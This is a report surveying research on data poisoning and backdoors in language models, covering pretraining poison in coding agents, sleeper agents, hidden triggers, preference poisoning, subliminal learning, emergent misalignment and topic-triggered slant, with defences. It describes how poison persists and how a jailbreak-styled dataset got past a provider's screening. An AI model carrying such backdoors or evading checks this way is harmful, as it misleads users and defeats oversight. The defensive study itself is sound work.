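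Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that this gives a false impression of safety.

*Sleeper Agents* starts with a backdoor that is already well established. Hubinger and colleagues planted it after pretraining by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. A hostile supplier who fine-tunes and publishes a model would have it, unlike an outsider who posts text on the web, so the experiment is more relevant to derivative models of unknown origin than to web poisoning.

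Later experiments have reproduced the finding only in part. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors survived, but the backdoor for harmful requests did not. The language switch mostly disappeared in the simulated safety training. Souly and colleagues point out that persistence in *Sleeper Agents* was strongest in larger models and in models trained to reason privately before answering. The later tests used smaller models and different training methods, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

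### A backdoor that reached a working agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the first test of whether pretraining poison can reach a working agent. They trained coding assistants from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison.

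The clean post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them on using a command line, and about 15,000 more on safety. The second stage was preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two forms of poison. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload, much like the poison in earlier studies. Statements were ordinary technical prose that presented the link between trigger and payload as fact. The researchers tested both forms with the company's file paths (the ordinary trigger) and with a rare string (the rare trigger).

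The table shows results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. The first figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. The figure in brackets is the share of individual attempts that produced it.

| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, ordinary trigger | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
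| Statements, rare trigger | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Demonstrations, ordinary trigger | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Demonstrations, rare trigger | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

On a single attempt, even the most effective combination worked only about half the time. With the rare trigger, 1.8% of attempts succeeded, and 10.5% of prompts had at least one success in 32 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, that share would have been roughly 40%. It was much lower because some prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did.

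Clean models that went through the same pipeline never produced the payload. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The ordinary trigger also worked on file paths that were not in the poison. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths from the training text. The model had evidently learned a general pattern, so the attacker does not need to know the exact folders on a victim's machine.

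Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor easier to see. With statements and the ordinary trigger, its success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% across three runs straight after pretraining, with a range of 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%, and it barely changed in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model has not yet learned the agent's chat format. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore greatly underestimate the problem.

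They also suggest that statements have an advantage because they teach the model something closer to a fact, which examples of ordinary tool use do not contradict. Demonstrations teach a way of responding in a conversation, which clean conversations can overwrite. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but the explanation is consistent with the simulated safety training by Souly and colleagues, where clean examples worked well when they contradicted the payload. Statements are also harder to filter out of training data, since ordinary prose is harder to spot than a chat transcript.

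When the poison consisted of statements, attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison, so a larger dose does not explain the rise. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, and results varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs. The pipeline also lacked a stage like Olmo 3's additional training on selected material between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how such a stage affects poison.

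### How far the figure of 250 documents applies

Together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents can corrupt any model, because the 92.7% result required a poison rate of 0.1%. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the corpus, so 0.1% of that corpus would be roughly 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as 250.

With less poison, the attack became very weak. Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with statements and the rare trigger, using one training run at each rate. The share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005% it was 1.4%, a slight rise that is probably noise, and only 0.07% of single attempts succeeded. The same tasks never produced the payload without the trigger, so the backdoor had not vanished. An attacker who could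 reach many users might accept such low odds.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five single runs across all three model sizes. None of those models produced the payload after post-training.

The comparison with the earlier study is not quite fair, because the documents differed in length. A rate of 0.1% in 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, so 500,000 documents would average about 200 tokens each. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about as many tokens as 2,500 of the short ones. The payloads also differed, and reproducing an exact command is harder than producing gibberish. In addition, Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

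It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents determines if a backdoor survives post-training. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into the training data for models of all three sizes. The larger models got more clean text, so the poison rate fell from 0.07% for the smallest to 0.01% for the largest. The backdoor's success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poison rate explains this pattern. Each model was trained only once, so the pattern may reflect chance differences between runs.

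The largest gap in the evidence concerns the most dangerous combination, statements with an ordinary trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues found that this attack works with about 500,000 documents and fails with 250, but they tested no amounts in between. The threshold could therefore be a few thousand documents or a few hundred thousand.

The difference affects how realistic the attack is. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, getting 2,500 documents into a corpus would take about 1.9 million attempts, and getting 500,000 in would take about 385 million. An attacker who owns websites would not need comments, but crawlers would still have to collect all that text and filters would have to let it through.

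For simple payloads, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes with the size of the corpus, so a developer cannot rely on a large corpus as a defence. If a few hundred documents are enough, an attacker can offset a filter that removes 90% of the poison by planting ten times as much.

### Triggers that never appear in the training data

In the attacks described so far, the poison openly connects a trigger to the behaviour the attacker wants, so someone who knew what to look for could search the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a response to a secret prompt even when neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data. They meant the method to protect dataset owners, who could hide a signal in their data and later check whether a company had trained a model on it.

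Each piece of training text pushes the model's weights in a direction described by its gradient. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response made of random tokens, then uses a separate model to construct other text that pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures how similar they are, with 1 being a perfect match. A model that trains on the constructed text changes somewhat as if it had trained on the secret pair.

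Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt. Their models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most probable continuations. The vocabulary had about 49,000 tokens, so a random token had a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. For the largest model, the probability of getting as many matches by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Benchmark scores did not fall noticeably, and larger models learned the secret more readily than smaller ones.

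This attack is not yet practical against a commercial model. The attacker has to know how the target model splits text into tokens, and needs enough computing power to train a similar model. The constructed text is a jumble of words, and an existing quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. The secret responses were at most ten random tokens, far from a useful command or a convincing false claim, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether they survive post-training. But the result does mean that failing to find a trigger in the training data does not rule out a backdoor, even when the corpus is fully open.

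## Fine-tuning without importing poison

Fine-tuning data is easier to exploit than pretraining data but harder to reach. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that the datasets are small, so a few dozen bad examples can be a noticeable share, and training usually goes over them several times. Each example also shows the model how to answer a request, which is what the attacker wants to change. However, an attacker can't get examples into a private dataset just by posting them online, because someone has to let them in.

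### Who can add examples

Developers build instruction datasets by combining existing ones, generating examples with a language model or having people write them, according to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026). Combining public datasets can bring in data from many strangers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of FLAN-PaLM, a Google model whose fine-tuning data came from more than a thousand open datasets. Contractors who write examples have direct access to the dataset, and users have some access too if the developer trains on their prompts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When a language model generates the examples, an attacker who controls that model can poison them without access to the dataset.

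When a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, an outsider may control only part of each example. For instance, an attacker who files support tickets controls the questions but not the answers, which the company's staff write. This makes an attack harder but not impossible.

### Poisoned instructions

Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that about 100 poisoned examples could change how a model handles a chosen phrase. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They took about 500 training examples from each of ten datasets labelled for sentiment or toxic language, and poisoned five of the datasets. The poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned James Bond, an arbitrary trigger phrase, but were labelled positive.

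They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model labelled as positive 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

A weaker version of the attack used only correct labels. Wan and colleagues picked positive texts that contained the trigger many times and that a model tended to misclassify as negative. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these texts and 77.6% with 400. A company that checked every label, or wrote every answer itself, would end up with the same labels.

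In a second experiment, they tried to make the model fail at any task, such as writing titles, when the trigger appeared. The poisoned model often replied with only a character or two. The attack depended heavily on how widely they spread the poison. When they put 756 poisoned examples into only two training tasks, the model did barely worse than a clean one. The same number spread over 36 tasks lowered scores by more than 40 points. Someone who can add examples to only a few tasks in a varied dataset may therefore do limited damage.

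These models are old and most of the tests involved choosing a label, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a current assistant. The number of examples is more reliable, since Souly and colleagues later needed slightly fewer to plant a simple backdoor in a hosted OpenAI model.

### Poisoned preferences

Preference data is harder to exploit. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers. The attacker writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the assistant to comply with any harmful request that contains the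 trigger.

They simulated this on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safe answer higher about 73% of the time, with or without the trigger. After they poisoned 212 comparisons (0.5%), it did so for only 42.5% of prompts with the trigger, while its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed the same.

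The finished assistant was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000, were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough for an attack on a single topic, such as murder, or for a weaker general backdoor if the reinforcement learning went over the prompts twice. This is partly because the attacker can't write the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

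Their assumptions mostly favour the attacker. They assume that nobody checks the labels, that the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers, and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. They mention that having different people write the prompt and rank the answers would be an easy improvement. Simply searching for harmful text would not work, because this kind of dataset is supposed to contain harmful prompts.

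The 5% figure comes from one dataset and two fairly small models, but it suggests that limiting each contractor's share of the comparisons gives a developer real protection, unless several contractors work together. The protection is weaker if the developer automatically trains on ratings from anonymous users, because one person can open many accounts.

### What a provider's screening catches

A customer who uploads poisoned data to a trusted provider's fine-tuning service still gets a poisoned model. The provider may have trained the original model carefully, but fine-tuning is meant to make it learn from the customer's examples. The provider can only help if it recognises the bad examples or notices harmful changes in the finished model.

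Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's screening on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. They tried three kinds of poison: compliant answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a version of the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* that is triggered by the year.

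The screening worked best on the first kind. OpenAI evaluated the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, found that they behaved harmfully and disabled them. It did not evaluate the fine-tuned versions of the two older models, and both learned to give some harmful answers. On political bias, the screening stopped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models became significantly biased, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score. Most of the models failed to learn the code backdoor, though this was more luck than screening. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well from 100 examples, and OpenAI did not block the model.

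Bowen and colleagues also found a way past the check that had worked. They reworded the harmful examples in the style of a known jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. OpenAI rejected a dataset that contained only these examples, but accepted one that was 2% these examples and 98% ordinary text from books. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests in that style before the training and 4% afterwards. One researcher thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

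That last attack concerns a customer who wants a harmful model. The bias result matters more to an honest customer with poisoned data, because a dataset can become slanted without any attacker. Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that wants a balanced model for editing news articles but collects too many articles from one side. A filter for harmful content is unlikely to flag any single article.

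All four models are old, and OpenAI may have improved its screening since. Still, a customer should assume that a provider checks for obviously dangerous content and whether the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, but not whether it now favours a supplier or writes worse code in certain situations. A provider that claims to check for more should be able to describe its test.

### PoisonForge

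*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for poison that is triggered by a type of task, without an unusual phrase. For example, when asked for a poem, the model mentions a place, year, animal or person of the attacker's choice, but it behaves normally on other tasks. The payloads are harmless stand-ins for something like hidden advertising.

Researchers fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. Across 16 versions of the attack on poem-writing, the attacker's content appeared in 38.8% of poems on average. With the version that worked best on each model, it appeared in more than 70% of poems for 11 of the 12 models, and in 91.5% at most. The content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

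The models sometimes learned a general rule from very few examples. In one version, the poisoned poems had to mention a year from a list of 56, and the ten examples used only seven different years. The trained models used 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poison. A customer who searched the model's output for the seven planted years would miss most of the effect.

The attack was weaker where the task constrained the answer more. On two story-writing tasks with more detailed instructions, average success was 22.0% and 12.3%. Success also fell as answers got longer. When each poisoned example mentioned the same name or word once, the model repeated it in 33.7% of 100-word answers and 11.4% of 1,000-word answers.

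Some of the customer's choices greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. When Sun and colleagues trained models with LoRA, a common way of training an adapter, the average attack success rate was 43.1%, compared with 4.7% when they updated all the weights. They attribute this to LoRA concentrating the change in a small number of parameters. But the comparison doesn't show that LoRA is the cause, because they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate alone makes poisoning much easier. In a separate test, training the models to predict the instruction as well as the answer cut the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

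It is still unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally learned harmful answers and political bias faster. The trend for the code backdoor was similar but not statistically significant. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models seemed less vulnerable, possibly because the smallest was unusually weak. Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of size. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to bias, but that it was somewhat harder to make their largest model output nonsense. Li and colleagues found that attack success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. A customer can't get much protection by choosing a model of a certain size.

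### Traits that pass through generated text

Developers often fine-tune one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up the teacher's traits even when the text has no visible connection to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes named the same animal when asked for its favourite. The effect was reliable in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also appeared in an open-weight Qwen model.

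At first the effect seemed to require a teacher and student built on the same base model, which would make it much less useful to an attacker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports that condition. In its tests with three animals, no preference passed between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student trained on an Olmo teacher's numbers chose tigers in 2.6% of its answers, compared with 8.4% for a Qwen model without that training.

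*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later reported that the teacher and student do not have to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture for subliminal learning to occur. Its experiments used base models, while the failed transfers between Olmo and Qwen used finished assistants, so the results may not conflict. A shared base model probably makes the effect stronger, but a customer can't count on a different base model to prevent it.

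Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, turned the effect into an attack on realistic datasets. They report that it works whichever model writes the data and whichever model trains on it. It survived all 11 defences they tried on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They also used it to plant behaviour that appears only after a password. They say that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison got into the dataset cannot filter it out, and recommend examining the trained model instead, including its internal workings.

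Other findings support this. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits passed through faithful paraphrases and even through text that contradicted those traits. The signal evidently lies in small statistical habits of the teacher's writing, which a filter based on meaning will not detect.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) presents evidence that the same route can carry skills and backdoors. In one test, a teacher learned a numerical task and then wrote lists of words, and the student learned the task from 250,000 of these lists and 10,000 general answers with all the digits removed. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It failed when the student trained on the text alone, which is all a dataset buyer normally gets. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect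 to LoRA. If so, updating all the weights would avoid it, but that costs more.

A customer should treat the model that writes its training data as a supplier. If it would not deploy a model of unknown origin, it should not train on that model's output either, even if the text looks harmless.

### Misbehaviour beyond the subject of the data

Bad examples on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A likely explanation is that the model learns something about what kind of assistant it should be, as well as a way of writing code. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 follow-up which argues that this training draws on a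 persona the model had already learned.

Even without an attacker, a company could get a similar result by fine-tuning on an old code base full of security holes or on the transcripts of an aggressive sales team. A customer who tests a fine-tuned model only on its intended job may not see the damage.

### Preparing the data

The easiest protection is for the customer to record where each example came from: the source, the date, the person or account that added it and, if a model wrote it, the exact model and version. If a source turns out to be bad, the customer can then remove everything that came from it, although the record does not stop poison from getting in. Without the record, one bad source can cast doubt on the whole dataset.

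Next, the customer should limit who can add or change examples, and have a second person approve changes. Capping each contributor's share of the examples, both overall and within each kind of task, also helps. A 1% cap would make the attacks on preference data much harder, but it would not stop the attack in PoisonForge, which succeeded with ten examples.

Removing duplicates and near-duplicates before inspection leaves less to read and stops a contributor from multiplying the effect of one example by submitting it many times. An attacker can get past this step by wording every example differently, which is easy to do with a language model.

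Someone should then read a random sample. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a poison rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads 300 examples has a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. At 0.1%, the reviewer has to read about 3,000 for the same chance. A dataset of 1,000 examples is small enough to read in full, which is a good reason to prefer small datasets that someone has checked. The reviewer also has to recognise the poison, and a poem that mentions Guatemala doesn't look suspicious. Sorting the examples by source and task helps, because ten poems about Guatemala are easier to notice when they are next to each other.

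Searching for strange words is less effective than it once was. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an emotional tone, such as anger or humility, as the trigger. They had a language model rewrite 364 ordinary instructions (about 1% of the training set) in that tone, and paired each one with the attacker's answer. These backdoors worked more than 98% of the time on their main models, which had about 7 billion parameters. The attack still worked at a high rate after word filtering and after an attempt to separate out the poisoned examples by clustering.

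### How good a filter has to be

An automatic filter can check every example, but the share of poison it must catch rises quickly with the amount that arrives. This share is called recall. Suppose N poisoned examples arrive and the attack fails if fewer than T remain. A filter with recall r leaves N × (1 − r) of them, so the customer needs

r > 1 − T/N

The table shows the recall that a filter must exceed for two values of T.

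| Poisoned examples that arrive | If the attack needs 100 | If the attack needs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

The first column of results roughly fits the older attacks on instructions, and the second fits PoisonForge. In practice, the customer knows neither N nor T. Attacks also weaken gradually as the amount of poison falls, so T is only a rough boundary.

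Real filters have fallen well short of 96%. Wan and colleagues removed the examples that a partly trained model predicted worst, since wrong labels tend to be harder to predict. To catch half of the 100 poisoned examples, they had to discard 6.3% of a dataset of about 5,000, including roughly 265 good examples. After retraining, the attack still caused errors on 35.2% of the triggered texts, down from 92.8%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3%.

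The method also depended on measuring the errors early in training. Wan and colleagues measured them after two passes through the data. After six, the model had learned the poison too, and they would have had to discard 53.2% of the dataset to catch half of the poison. The method would probably do worse on poison with correct labels or natural-sounding answers.

Two different filters can catch more poisoned examples than one. If each catches 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. They usually miss more than that, because an example that gets past one filter tends to get past the other. Reducing N by controlling who can add examples is often more effective than improving a filter from 96% to 99%.

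Customers can also train for less time. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two passes instead of ten, the attack's success fell from 92.8% to 21.4%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 4.5%. The attack weakened because the model learned the ordinary task faster than the poison. A customer who sees little improvement after the first few passes therefore has a security reason to stop there.

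### Rewriting the examples

A customer can have a language model rewrite all the training examples instead of deciding which to discard. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested a version of this in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, a search finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. The rewriter receives these as a guide, along with the original example and an instruction to remove any malicious content. Fine-tuning then uses only the rewritten text.

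Rewriting with harmless examples was tested against five known backdoors in four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, an average of 74.6% of triggered harmful requests got past the models' refusals. Rewriting reduced this to 30.7%, and plain paraphrasing reduced it to 41.0%. The best of the other defences, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model answers, reduced it to 49.0%. In a timing test, rewriting raised the total time for training and testing from 4.7 minutes to 6.5 minutes, while the token-replacing defence raised it to 33.7 minutes.

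The test was unusually harsh because half of the 800 training examples were poisoned. A real customer would probably face a much lower poisoning rate, and the remaining success rate might then be lower too. Halloran and Bhatt tested a lower poisoning rate with a different attack, using the method of Bowen and colleagues with 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 and no trigger. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

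| Model | Before fine-tuning | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, paraphrased | Poisoned, rewritten with harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.7 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.2 | 70.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 20.3 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.1 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 33.4 |

Paraphrasing did not help the Llama models, probably because it leaves most harmful content in place. Adding harmless examples helped every model. It brought the smaller Qwen model almost back to its behavior before fine-tuning. The larger Llama model still complied with a third of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% before fine-tuning, so it should not be treated as safe.

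Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. The experiments are better evidence, because the proof does not quantify the gain and assumes that such examples push the rewriter toward treating the text as harmless, which is most of the conclusion.

Every attack in these tests aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests, which gives the rewriter something recognisable to remove. A PoisonForge poem or a mild preference for one brand would be harder to recognise. Graf and colleagues found that most brand claims survive rewriting, and the hidden signals in *Phantom Transfer* survived paraphrasing too.

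Rewriting also brings in another supplier. Halloran and Bhatt used an openly shared derivative model with its refusals removed, and trained on its output. Because of the risk of subliminal learning, a customer should use a rewriter that it would trust to write the whole dataset. Rewriting a clean dataset did not lower the four models' average scores on seven general benchmarks, but those tests would not reveal a changed dose in a medical answer or a missing condition in a contract. Reading such data carefully is safer than rewriting it automatically.

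### Comparing the model before and after

After fine-tuning, the customer can give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and compare their answers. Prompts from the customer's own tasks are more revealing than standard benchmarks, because poison like that in PoisonForge has no secret trigger and appears whenever someone asks for the poisoned task. Benchmark scores barely changed in PoisonForge, so they are not enough on their own. A simple program can count the names, brands, places and web links in several hundred answers from each model and list those that became much more common. A person can then check whether the training data gives a good reason for the change.

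The prompts should also cover harmful requests, politically sensitive questions and subjects unrelated to the training. These can reveal lost refusals, slanted opinions and emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is clean, so a drop in refusals is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone attacked the dataset. This comparison will usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

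The customer should keep the original model, a fixed copy of each dataset and the training settings. If something looks wrong, it is better to remove the suspect source and train again from the last good version than to try to fix the model with more training. The backdoors that Liu and colleagues planted still worked at a high rate after further fine-tuning on clean examples. A customer who trained an adapter can detach it to recover the original model exactly. If the customer has merged the adapter into the model's weights, they can recover the original only from a saved copy.

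## Slanted facts, opinions and code

A customer who fine-tunes a model can compare the result with the original model, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a politician sees only the answer. If poisoned training data has made that answer false, it will usually look like an ordinary mistake, and there may be no odd string or suspicious command to find.

General tests do little to detect a planted false fact. Halloran and Bhatt note that standard safety benchmarks can expose trigger-free poison that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but a false fact doesn't change how the model responds to those requests. To catch it, a tester has to ask about the right subject and already know the correct answer.

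### False medical facts

Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on medical knowledge by altering the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics together appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields.

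Models trained on the altered text gave more false answers on the targeted topics. They also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the misinformation did not cover, so a tester might notice a problem without guessing the attacker's topic. When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained false information. TechSpot gives no figure for a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the 7% came from the poisoning. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, says this amount of misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

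The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean one. Instruction tuning and prompt changes did not repair the damage. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, however, fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference from the larger models. Graf and colleagues measured probabilities on short comparisons, while Alber and colleagues examined medical answers, and it is unclear which result applies better to commercial assistants.

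The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That price covers only writing the articles. An attacker who had to place them as web comments would need about 31 million attempts at the 0.13% inclusion rate from Dolma 3. But the estimate assumes that the amount of poison has to grow with the corpus, and Souly and colleagues later found that it does not have to for a simple backdoor. The real number of articles could therefore be much lower.

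Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the condition it treats. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph contains the stated connection. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. This figure is the program's sensitivity, which doesn't count false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful and the program also flagged 10% of the sound ones, it would catch about 92 harmful answers and wrongly flag 990 sound ones.

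The check works with any model and runs on ordinary hardware, so a customer could apply it to a hosted model. But it depends on the graph being accurate, and even curated medical literature contains outdated treatments. A similar check would also be hard to build for political opinions or the merits of rival products.

A false medical answer can come from edits to a model's weights rather than from its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

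### Opinions on a chosen topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, showed how a few dozen fine-tuning examples could turn a model against a person or company. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The poisoned model should then behave as follows:

- if the question x is about the topic, it answers as if the user had written x followed by the instruction;
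- otherwise, it answers x normally.

To make the poisoned data, the researchers had ChatGPT write questions about the topic. They gave each question, with the instruction attached, to another OpenAI model and kept its slanted answer. They then deleted the instruction, so the training data contained only ordinary questions and slanted answers, and the model trained on it had to infer the rule.

They replaced 520 (1%) of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early assistant built on Meta's Llama, with these slanted ones, and trained a separate model for each topic and direction. The table shows the share of answers to 200 test questions that another model rated as negative or positive about the topic.

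| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, poisoned to be negative | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers, poisoned to be positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% | 73.0% |

Much less poison still had an effect. With 52 examples (0.1%), 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. More than 520 examples made little difference, probably because some questions, such as whose vice president he was, leave no room for a slant.

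Yan and colleagues suggest that the attack worked best on the topic of OpenAI because the model's pretraining data contained relatively little about the company, whereas people have argued publicly about abortion for decades. If so, a small company or a new medicine would be an easier target than a famous politician.

The trigger is the topic of the question, so no particular word has to appear. Questions about comparable topics got nearly normal answers.

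Anyone who raises the targeted subject gets slanted answers but may not recognise the slant. GPT-4 rated the quality of the poisoned model's answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the clean model, but when the researchers read such answers, they found the bias hard to identify without outside references. A reader who sees one critical answer about a politician has little reason to suspect the training data. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many answers with another model's.

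The drop in quality made the poisoned examples easier to filter out. The researchers had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded those with low scores, which removed most of the poison in most tests. The filter worked less well on examples slanted either way on abortion and on those praising Biden. Asking the poisoned Alpaca model to avoid bias had almost no effect. The researchers also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In that model, the same request reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

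### Flaws in suggested code

Yan and colleagues also used their method to make Alpaca insert a chosen line into Python programs. With 520 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to 164 Python problems, but in only 3.0% of answers about another language, Java. The model solved as many Python problems as before, so testing whether its programs worked would not have revealed the attack.

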